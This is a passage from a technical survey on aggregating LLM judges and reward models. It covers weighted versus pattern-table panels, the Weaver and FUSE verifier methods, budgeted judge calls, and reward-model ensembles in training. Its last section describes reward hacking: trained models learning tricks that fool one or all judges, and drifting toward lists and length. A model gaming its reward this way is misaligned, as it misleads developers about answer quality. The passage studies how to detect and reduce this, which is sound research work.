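These results provide better support for Li's advice to keep weak judges than Li's own experiment did. With learned weights, keeping all seven judges gave the same or slightly lower error on every dataset than using validation items to choose how many to keep. With a table of patterns, dropping judges lowered the error on all four datasets. Whether to drop judges therefore depends partly on the aggregation rule.

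Because the selection loop also measures every gain with a table, it can miss useful judges. On RewardBench, it stopped at an average of 1.8 judges, with an error of 0.029, while stacking all seven with learned weights reached 0.020. The remaining judges had useful information, but adding any one of them to the table produced too small a gain to clear the threshold. Stacking needs every judge's vote, however, so the evaluator pays for seven calls per item instead of about two.

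### Informative judges and too few labels

Seven judges answering yes or no can produce $2^7 = 128$ patterns of votes. If they can also declare a tie, there are 2,187 patterns, and if they instead give ratings from 1 to 5, there are 78,125. A table needs a separate estimate for each pattern, while stacking the seven judges requires only seven weights and a constant.

A judge can therefore be informative in principle and useless with the labels at hand. Suppose $M$ patterns are equally common, the evaluator has $n$ labels, and the label varies within each pattern with an average variance of $\sigma^2$. Estimating the table then adds an error of roughly

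$$\frac{M\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a panel has four yes-or-no judges and $\sigma^2$ is 0.2. Adding a fifth judge doubles the number of patterns from 16 to 32, which adds 16 × 0.2 / $n$, or 3.2/$n$, to the estimation error. With 200 labels, the added error is 0.016, so a judge with a true gain of 0.010 makes the forecasts worse. It helps only above 320 labels. If the same judge were the seventh to join, it would need about 1,280. With a weighted sum, a new judge adds only one number to estimate, which adds about 0.2/$n$ to the error. If the sum can capture the whole gain, 20 labels are enough.

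Real votes are less evenly spread, because judges often agree and many patterns hardly ever occur. Fewer patterns therefore matter, but some items still have a pattern that is missing from the table. On JailbreakBench, with 96 labels, the companion study found no such items when one judge voted, but they made up 21% of the test items when all seven did. For those items, the table could only give the overall average.

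*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* compared the two approaches on the four datasets using between 20 and 800 labels, for 20 combinations of dataset and label count. It used validation items to choose the number of judges for each approach and the weighting method. Weighting had lower error in 16 of the 20 cases, and in 11 of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The table had lower error in the other four, but by at most 0.0023, and none of those differences was clear. The 20 comparisons are not independent because they reuse four datasets, and three of the four cases where the table did better come from the same Arena100K votes.

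On LLMBar, the lead of weighting grew from 0.004 with 20 labels to 0.021 with 300, so a shortage of labels does not fully explain it. One reason for the lead is that weighting could use all seven judges, while the chosen table used only about four even with the most labels.

A table is worth using when the meaning of one vote depends on the others. The companion study tested this on artificial data in which the label depends on whether the number of yes votes from six judges is odd or even. No weighted sum of the votes can express this rule. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 512. A loop that adds one judge at a time would never find this panel, because any five of the six votes give no information about the label.

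The real data showed little sign of such effects. Adding the product of each pair of votes to the weighted sum did not lower its error on any of the four datasets. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise gained little from letting the links between judges differ by label.

Weighting judges by their accuracy still requires more than a handful of labels. With only 16 labelled items on LLMBar, the weighted panel had an error of 0.260, again worse than predicting 50% for every item. With 64, its error was 0.205, lower than that of the best single judge chosen with several hundred labels.

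### Accurate models that make the same mistakes

The most common shortcut is to rank the candidates by accuracy and take the top few. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that this is the best choice if all the models are better than chance and err independently, but it may not be when models share errors. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.160. Adding a second model that makes exactly the same mistakes doesn't change the score, while adding an independent one that is right only 70% of the time improves it to 0.143.

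Turkmen and colleagues also add one model at a time, but they measure its contribution by conditional mutual information, $I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$. This is how much the best achievable NLL falls when model $j$'s answer $X_j$ is added to the answers $X_S$ already collected. Conditional gain is the same quantity with a different scoring rule.

An older rule from statistics rewards each candidate for its own accuracy and subtracts a penalty for agreeing with the models already chosen. This works badly because accurate models agree mostly by being right together. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If errors are unrelated to the true label, the correct formula has a third term:

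$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S),$$

where $E_j$ records whether model $j$ is wrong. The last term gives back part of the penalty, because a known pattern of shared errors helps a forecaster interpret the answers. Without this term, the rule picked GPT-4.1 nano, the second-weakest of 12 models in one run, as early as the third step.

The tests used medical exam questions, rewritten as yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was right. Answering these questions resembles judging a short answer but not comparing two long ones. The four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, and their errors correlated more strongly with each other than with those of other developers' models. Turkmen and colleagues' method kept two of the four and added models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, although the Google model was only 72.9% accurate.

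With five models, this panel was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on 16.9% in one of the runs. Compared with using GPT-5-chat alone, the four extra calls therefore gained nothing when models were picked by accuracy, and about half a percentage point when they were picked by what they added to the panel.

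Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how far such panels could improve with unlimited models. They assume that each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a cut-off, and that any two models' scores have correlation $\rho$. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate of the best rule cannot fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

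where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average $\rho$ on the medical questions was 0.55. At that correlation, an endless supply of models that are each right 75% of the time would still be wrong on 18% of questions.

In practice, adding models eventually raised the error rate. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a panel of six selected models was wrong 14.1% of the time and a panel of all 13 was wrong 17.1%, more often than GPT-4.1 alone (15.0%). These panels also relied on a table of patterns. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and Turkmen and colleagues had 8,000 labelled questions to learn them from. They did not test learned weights in the main comparison, so part of the increase in errors may come from using the table rather than from the extra models.

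### Dividing a budget among judges

The methods so far ask each judge once, but for numerical ratings an evaluator can also spend the budget on repeated calls. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to distribute one judge's calls over items, with more calls for items on which its ratings vary more. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices.

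Suppose that for a given item, judge $j$ costs $c_j$ per call and gives ratings that average out to the true score, with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The best average weights each rating by $1/\sigma_j^2$. If the evaluator spends $b_j$ on judge $j$, the variance of that average is

$$\left(\sum_j \frac{b_j}{c_j\sigma_j^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Each dollar spent on judge $j$ adds $1/(c_j\sigma_j^2)$ to the sum, however much the evaluator has already spent, so the whole budget for the item should go to the judge with the lowest $c_j\sigma_j^2$. For example, a budget of 10 dollars covers ten calls to a judge that costs 1 dollar per call and has a variance of 1. Together, those calls give a variance of 0.1, half that of one call to a judge that costs 10 dollars and has a variance of 0.2.

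If ratings are independent and unbiased, a judge's mistakes average out over repeated ratings, so no single item needs a panel. The best judge may still differ between items. But real judges repeat many of their mistakes, as Yang and colleagues found when they asked one model the same question several times.

When each judge has its own persistent error, mixing judges improves accuracy. Suppose two equally priced judges give ratings with a variance of 1, and each also has a persistent error with a variance of 0.25, unrelated to the other's. Averaging ten ratings from one judge gives an expected squared error of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, while averaging five from each gives 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 for the same price.

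The rule for dividing money between items depends less on having several judges. The total squared error is smallest when spending on each item is proportional to the square root of its lowest $c_j\sigma_j^2$, so an item with four times the variance gets twice the money. If the goal is instead to minimise the largest error on any item, the item with four times the variance should get four times the money.

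An evaluator does not know these variances in advance, so Lee and colleagues first estimate them by calling every judge several times on every item. They add a safety margin so that a few identical ratings do not make a judge look perfectly consistent. They then allocate the rest of the budget using the rule. They prove that with a large enough budget, this does nearly as well as knowing the variances from the start. The budget required may be far beyond normal use, since the smallest one in their main simulation allows about 10,000 calls per item. The first phase fails if a judge runs at temperature 0 and gives an item the same rating every time, because its ratings then show no variance.

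In a test on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, the method had lower error than spreading calls evenly over three judges (Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 and a Qwen model). The test favoured the method because Lee and colleagues kept only items for which all three judges had the same most frequent rating, and treated that rating as the true score. They also gave all the judges the same price, so the test gives little evidence about trading quality against cost. Despite the favourable conditions, the error levelled off above zero as the budget grew. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because the judges' average ratings differed from the agreed score, an error that further calls to the same judge cannot remove.

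## Reward models and LLM judges together as answer checkers

A panel can also score many answers that a language model gives to the same question, so that the user sees only the one with the highest score. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called Weaver. Weaver mixes reward models and LLM judges more evenly than Li's panel, which has 100 reward models and four LLM judges, but the published tests don't show whether the mixture itself helps.

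### Producing a right answer and recognising it

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answers 42.9% of the questions in GPQA correctly on its first attempt. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. If the model answers each question 100 times, at least one answer is right for 81.0% of them. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independent answers include a right one is

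$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

so even a question that the model gets right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one right answer in 100.

A perfect selector would therefore score 81.0%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall from this ceiling the generation-verification gap, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the same name for a model's ability to pick, from its own samples, an answer that is better than a single draw.

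Returning the most common answer requires no panel, but it raises accuracy only to 47.4%, because on many questions the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested a method in which the model checks its own work, and accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the first attempt.

On multiple-choice questions, the ceiling (the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples) can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gets 28.3% of GPQA right on its first attempt, little better than guessing among four options, yet 95.2% of the questions have a right answer among its 100 answers. Much of that 95.2% comes from lucky guesses, which a panel can pick out only by working out the answer itself.

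### The members of the panel

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call every member of the panel a verifier, whether it is a reward model or an LLM judge. They took reward models from the top of two public leaderboards and excluded any that ranked answers no better than chance. The LLM judges reason about an answer and then label it right or wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count 33 verifiers in the main panel, but Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the published data in *FUSE*, list 32.

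| Type | Verifiers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 8 | 32 to 405 billion |
| Reward models that score a whole answer | 17 | 2 to 8 billion (ten models), 20 to 72 billion (seven) |
| Process reward models, which score each step | 7 scores from 3 models | 7 billion |

Some of these verifiers are closely related, since the lowest, highest and average step scores from one process reward model count as three verifiers. The paper's abstract describes verifiers with 70 billion parameters or fewer, but the panel includes a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B.

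A second panel checks answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It uses 16 scores from 13 reward models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, and no LLM judges.

### From raw scores to a weighted vote

Suppose a panel of one reward model and two LLM judges has to choose between answers X and Y. The reward model, whose scores range from −4 to 12 across the dataset, gives X an 8 and Y a 2. Both LLM judges reject X and approve Y.

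Weaver first puts every verifier's scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

X gets 0.75 from the reward model and Y gets 0.375. A single extreme score would squeeze the others together. The paper also describes a version that avoids this by mapping the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1. Averaging the three verifiers' scores at this point gives 0.25 for X and 0.79 for Y, so an unweighted panel would return Y.

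Next, Weaver turns the reward model's scores into votes, which the judges' verdicts already are. It uses a small labelled set to choose the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the reward model approves X and rejects Y.

Weaver then drops verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote. If between 20% and 80% of the answers in a dataset are right, it removes any verifier that approves fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. If fewer than 20% are right, it removes only verifiers that approve more than 80%, and if more than 80% are right, only those that approve fewer than 20%. In the example, the reward model approves 48% of all answers and the judges approve 68% and 58%, so all three stay.

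To estimate how reliable the verifiers are, Weaver uses how often they agree. Like Dawid–Skene, it assumes that their votes are independent once the right verdict is fixed. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, which Weaver estimates from the labelled set. Let $t_i$ be the share of right answers that verifier $i$ approves, and $f_i$ the share of wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is

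$$r_i = \pi t_i + (1-\pi) f_i,$$

and verifiers $i$ and $j$ both approve an answer with probability

$$\pi t_i t_j + (1-\pi) f_i f_j.$$

Weaver searches for the values of $t$ and $f$ that best match the observed rates for all verifiers and pairs. With three verifiers, the calculation is short. Subtracting $r_i r_j$ from the rate of joint approval leaves the covariance

$$c_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j).$$

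Suppose 40% of answers are right. The reward model and the first judge both approve 36.0% of answers, the reward model and the second judge 31.2%, and the two judges 40.4%. The covariances are then 0.0336, 0.0336 and 0.0096, and for the reward model

$$t-f = \sqrt{\frac{0.0336 \times 0.0336}{0.24 \times 0.0096}} = 0.7.$$

Combined with its 48% approval rate, this means it approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The same calculation gives the judges' rates.

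| Verifier | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Effect of approval on the odds | Effect of rejection on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 90% | 20% | × 4.5 | × 0.125 |
| First LLM judge | 80% | 60% | × 1.33 | × 0.5 |
| Second LLM judge | 70% | 50% | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |

Before any votes, the odds that an answer is right are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. For X, the votes raise the odds to 0.67 × 4.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a probability of 47%. For Y, the odds fall to 0.16, a probability of 13%, so Weaver returns X.

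Weaver needs labels for only a few questions, but it needs them for 100 answers to each question. Labelling 5% of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, means labelling 2,500 answers to 25 questions. This is easy with an answer key, but would take much more work for a task where a person had to read every answer. In one test, Weaver averaged 79.0% over four benchmarks with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with labels for 5%, with no further gain from more labels.

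### Accuracy against simpler selectors

Lee and colleagues reran the Weaver code and corrected several figures in the original paper. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B with 100 answers per question. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, and MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The MMLU results cover only that benchmark's college-level questions.

| How the answer is chosen | GPQA | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU | MMLU Pro |
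|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 42.3% | 78.0% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 49.5% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Best single verifier | 59.1% | 50.8% | 87.2% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| Unweighted average of all verifiers | 60.1% | 57.6% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Weaver | 66.4% | 64.1% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Perfect selector | 81.0% | 75.3% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

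The corrections affect the paper's best-known claim. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond and an average of 87.7% over the last four benchmarks in the table, just above the 86.7% of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The corrected GPQA Diamond score of 64.1% lowers the average to 85.7%, which is just below o3-mini but still well above the 68.2% for Llama's first answers.

Most of the improvement comes from simply having a panel. Over the same four benchmarks, the unweighted average scores 82.4%, so Weaver's filtering and weighting add 3.3 points. The original paper reports a gain of 17 points over unweighted averaging, but the average in its main comparison covers only the ten reward models with the highest RewardBench scores. That average scores 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer, so a high RewardBench score was a poor guide to which models could check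 these answers.

The case for Weaver is stronger when labels are scarce. With labels for 1% of questions, logistic regression on the verifiers' scores got 70.5% on MATH500, less than taking the first answer, while Weaver got 90.4%. With labels for 5%, logistic regression averaged 86.1% over the four benchmarks in Lee and colleagues' tests, slightly more than Weaver.

Weaver did less well with the smaller panel. Over the same four benchmarks, it averaged 68.6% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, compared with 65.7% for the unweighted average and 68.4% for the best single verifier. On MATH500, it scored 74.8% and the best single verifier scored 82.8%, though finding that verifier requires labels.

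### The number and kind of verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a panel of up to 15 verifiers, adding the most accurate first. Accuracy rose by as much as 8.5 points over the best verifier alone, but the gains shrank as the panel grew. They attribute the shrinking gains to verifiers making the same errors on hard questions.

They also tested reward models and LLM judges separately, using the true labels to find the best of each kind. The last row of the table shows Weaver's results from the rerun.

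| Verifiers | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| Five best reward models | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |
| Best LLM judge | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Five best LLM judges | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |
| Weaver with the whole panel | 93.4% | 66.4% | 90.2% |

Reward models did better on MATH500 and MMLU Pro, and LLM judges did better on GPQA, which suggests that the two kinds could complement each other. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not run Weaver with only the reward models or only the LLM judges, or test a mixed group of five. The whole panel beats both groups of five on two benchmarks, but it is also more than six times as large. On MATH500, the panel does worse than the single best reward model. That model scores higher than the "best single verifier" in Lee and colleagues' table because they picked theirs by how well it separates right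 from wrong answers overall, rather than by how often its top choice is right.

Scoring with five different prompts worked less well than scoring with five different models. According to the paper's table, it lowered the average accuracy of the best reward model by 1.2 points and that of the best LLM judge by 1.6, although the paper's text describes small gains. Repeated evaluation can work better in other settings. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), one model compared recordings of robots attempting a task, and its accuracy rose from 81.5% with one evaluation to 87.4% with eight. That method uses the model's output probabilities instead of only its written verdict.

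Weaver benefited more from dropping poor verifiers than Li's advice to keep weak judges would suggest. Average accuracy was 79.4% with every verifier and 85.2% after removing those that approved nearly everything or nearly nothing. Almost all of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, where the original paper reports that accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. On MATH500 and MMLU Pro, removing only the verifiers that rejected nearly everything worked better.

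A weak verifier can do more harm here than in a vote with weights learned from many labels. As with other methods that learn from agreement, most of the panel must be better than chance. Each poor verifier also adds noise to the equations that determine the other verifiers' weights.

### One small model in place of the panel

Running more than 30 verifiers on 100 answers takes far more compute than generating the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability that an answer is right, a process called distillation. The model reads the question and answer together and returns one score. They trained it on 80% of the questions in each dataset and tested it on the other 20%.

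| Benchmark | First answer | Small model trained on 5% of questions | Small model trained on 80% | Full panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 78.4% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 42.6% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| MMLU | 82.6% | 83.5% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 90.2% |

These are the original paper's figures, so the GPQA Diamond row is probably too high. The paper reports that the small model retains 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy in one place and 98.7% in another, while the table implies 97.8%. But choosing the first answer already retains most of Weaver's accuracy. The small model keeps about 90% of the panel's improvement over the first answer.

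When the small model learned from only 5% of the questions, it kept none of the improvement. The panel therefore has to score a large set of similar questions before the small model can replace it, which saves computation only if many more such questions follow. The paper reports a 99.97% saving in computation, but also gives totals of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, a saving of 97%. The totals probably include generating the 100 answers, which takes the same computation either way.

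*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distils a panel's discussion instead of its scores. Several strong models judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, explained their verdicts, and debated when they disagreed. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the same verdict as human users. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write out such a discussion by itself, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 67.1% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Because human verdicts determined which discussions were kept, the model learned from human labels as well as from the panel.

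### When verifiers share errors

Weaver, like Dawid–Skene, can overestimate the reliability of judges that share errors. In the earlier example, suppose the two LLM judges share some errors and both approve 45.4% of answers instead of 40.4%, with everything else unchanged. Weaver would then overrate both judges, underrate the reward model and return Y, although X is still more likely to be right.

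Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.027 between the verifiers' scores in the larger panel and interpret it as a sign of useful diversity. But if verifiers can recognise right answers, their scores should correlate even when their errors are independent, because they tend to approve the same right answers. In the three-verifier example with independent errors, the correlations range from 0.04 to 0.14. An average near zero could mean that many verifiers recognise right answers poorly, or that positive and negative correlations cancel out. Lee and colleagues found large positive and negative correlations among the reward models, even when they analysed right and wrong answers separately.

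Other methods that assume independence did poorly on this data. In ten tests, five with each panel, Dawid–Skene always did worse than the unweighted average, and a related method did worse in seven. Weaver makes the same assumption but beat the average in eight tests and tied in one. Its labels and its filter for poor verifiers probably account for much of the difference. Weaver also reduces the correlations between verifiers before estimation, first by turning scores into votes and then by dropping the extreme verifiers.

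Lee and colleagues' own method, FUSE, uses no labels and tries to choose cut-offs at which the assumption roughly holds. It relies on a check that needs only the votes. Let $c_{ij}$ be the covariance of two verifiers' votes and $c_{ijk}$ the corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of three votes after subtracting each verifier's mean. If any three verifiers are independent once the right verdict is fixed, the ratio

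$$\frac{c_{ijk}}{c_{ij}}$$

depends only on verifier $k$ and is the same for every choice of $i$ and $j$. FUSE looks for cut-offs that make these ratios as constant as possible. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy, uses groups of three verifiers to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and fits a weighted sum of all the scores to those estimates.

Over the ten tests, FUSE averaged 73.1% and Weaver 73.0%, compared with 69.0% for the unweighted average. FUSE can also fit new weights for each question, while Weaver uses one set for a whole dataset, which matters when the questions vary. When Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks, Weaver scored 78.3% with the larger panel, below the unweighted average of 79.4%, while FUSE scored 81.8%.

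### Newer models and other tasks

The gains were much smaller with a stronger model answering harder questions. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro give 50 answers each to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many fields. They kept the 649 questions with at least one right answer, so a perfect selector would score 100%. The seven verifiers included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In a second test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 123 problems based on candidate problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nine open models served as verifiers.

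| How the answer is chosen | Humanity's Last Exam | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Best single verifier | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Unweighted average | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Weaver | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 54.3% | 63.8% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Weaver did slightly worse than taking the first answer, and even FUSE closed less than 5% of the gap to a perfect selector. Missing verdicts may have contributed, since they made up 8.6% of the total and Lee and colleagues recorded them as the lowest possible score. On the Olympiad problems, equal weights worked well because the verifiers were about equally accurate and made nearly independent errors. Weaver fell short there by about two problems.

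Weighting the judges in these two panels still gave mixed results with newer models. Neither panel contained a native reward model, so the results don't show whether adding reward models to LLM judges would help.

Weaver's weighting can also combine verifiers that are neither reward models nor LLM judges. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs that check whether a room plan or poster matches its description, for example whether the chairs face the music stands. With about ten labelled layouts, Weaver generally combined the programs better than majority vote, logistic regression or the best single program. But it failed with its original filter, because it could not handle programs that wrongly rejected good layouts, and good layouts were already rare. Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter with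 one that tests each program on the labelled layouts. Most of their improvement over LLM judges did not depend on Weaver, since the programs beat the judges under every voting rule they tried.

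## Panels used as a training reward

Developers also use judges' scores as a reward in training. A model writes several answers to each prompt, the judges score them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike Weaver, which picks among answers a model has already written, training changes what the model writes. It therefore makes answers that the judges overrate more common, including kinds that were too rare to matter when the judges were tested. Past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Reward hacking is the broader term for gaining reward in ways the developers would not want.

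Suppose an honest answer deserves 7 and two judges both give it 7. The model can also produce tricks, which deserve only 4.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average | Lowest score | Average minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Trick that fools judge 1 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Stronger trick that fools judge 1 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Trick that fools both | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

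With judge 1 alone, training would favour any of the tricks over the honest answer. Averaging stops the first trick but not the second, which is possible because reward models' scores have no upper limit. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement stops both. No rule in the table stops the trick that fools both judges.

Rare errors matter because training can make them common. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of answers have changed. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $R(y)$ its reward, the best policy (the trained model's way of answering) is

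$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses the trick that fools both judges, and the rest are honest. Answers this rare hardly affect the judges' accuracy on a test. But each scores 2 points more than an honest answer, so training with $\lambda = 0.2$ multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and they become 69% of all answers. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they reach only about 0.5%, but the larger penalty also holds back real improvements.

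### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules in the table. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled pairs, with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

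Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation when training a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 with either method eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their average score, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that averaging let the trained model exploit individual reward models. Panels of four reward models did noticeably better than panels of three, and adding a fifth helped little.

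Five reward models take more memory and computation than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. This version, which needs less of both, also reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward, but the three scores depend on the same underlying network.

The gold model makes results easy to measure, but the experiment can't detect that model's own biases. If it favours long answers, the experiment counts length as quality. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences collected from people and found more reward hacking. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model.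 This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but those from different pretraining runs often disagreed about which of several new answers was best. In one test, the largest reward models chose among a model's summaries of Reddit posts. A still larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the summarizing model's usual ones 90% of the time when a pretraining ensemble chose, 87.3% when a fine-tuning ensemble chose and 85.3% when a single reward model chose.

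The order was the same when the rewards were used for training. Over-optimisation was most obvious with single reward models, appeared in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, and was rarest with pretraining ensembles. Evaluation with a separate judge, Google's PaLM 2, showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model, probably because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles.

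Even the pretraining ensembles had weaknesses that every member shared. About 8% of the helpful-assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the model's answers after training with the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Training for factual accuracy, by contrast, made summaries shorter and left them with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer places for errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

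According to the theory in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as an ensemble grows, training against its average approaches the policy that is best for the average reward. This is the policy developers want if the members' errors are independent, because those errors cancel, but if the members share a bias, the policy is optimized for that bias.

Taking the lowest or median score also causes a problem, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its Bradley–Terry loss. If one model's scores for a prompt are all shifted up by 5, it may never give the lowest score, and then it has no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss, proportional to $(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$, which keeps each pair of scores centred near zero.

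In *The Perfect Blend* (2024), Xu and colleagues at Meta combined reward models with other kinds of judge, a method they call a "mixture of judges". A reward model scores each answer, while rule-based checks and LLM judges decide whether it meets requirements such as passing code tests or being factual. The judges' verdicts act as constraints, so a high reward cannot make up for a failed check. Xu and colleagues report that this prevented the severe reward hacking they saw on coding problems with a standard training method. An answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model must also pass the checks, which helps when the checks use different evidence, such as the result of running the code.

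### When another evaluator helps

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ask how much of the judges' error a search for high scores can exploit. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$'s error on an answer is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and $u_j$ belongs to one judge. With $J$ equally noisy judges, the average error $\bar e$ and the expected disagreement $D$ are

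$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

As with correlated votes, adding a judge reduces only the part of the error that the judges don't share. If the shared and individual parts each have variance 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. Adding a noisy judge can also make an equally weighted panel worse. If one judge has variance 1 and a second has variance 4, their average has variance 1.25, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

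The amount of disagreement in a panel gives no information about $c$. Judges disagree a lot but still have a reliable average if their errors are all individual, and they never disagree if their errors are all shared. A shared error looks the same as real quality in the scores, so detecting it requires outside evidence or an assumption like CARE's.

The main guarantee covers choosing the answer with the highest average score from $K$ candidates. If very large errors are rare enough and $v$ is the variance of the average error, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most

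$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from any constant the judges add to every answer. The expected loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice that. With 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one judge in the example, 2.04 for five and 1.86 for infinitely many. With 1,024 candidates, the limit for infinitely many judges is back to 2.63. More search can thus cancel everything that extra judges gained.

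The guarantee assumes that the errors stay equally well behaved as the search continues. Afrin and Shihab say it doesn't cover training that changes the model's answers until this assumption fails, which is the situation that matters most for over-optimisation.

Afrin and Shihab's experiments mostly test panels for choosing among answers rather than for training. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 school maths problems, and five reward models from three families scored them. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels. On the 120 test problems, the full panel picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its picks less.

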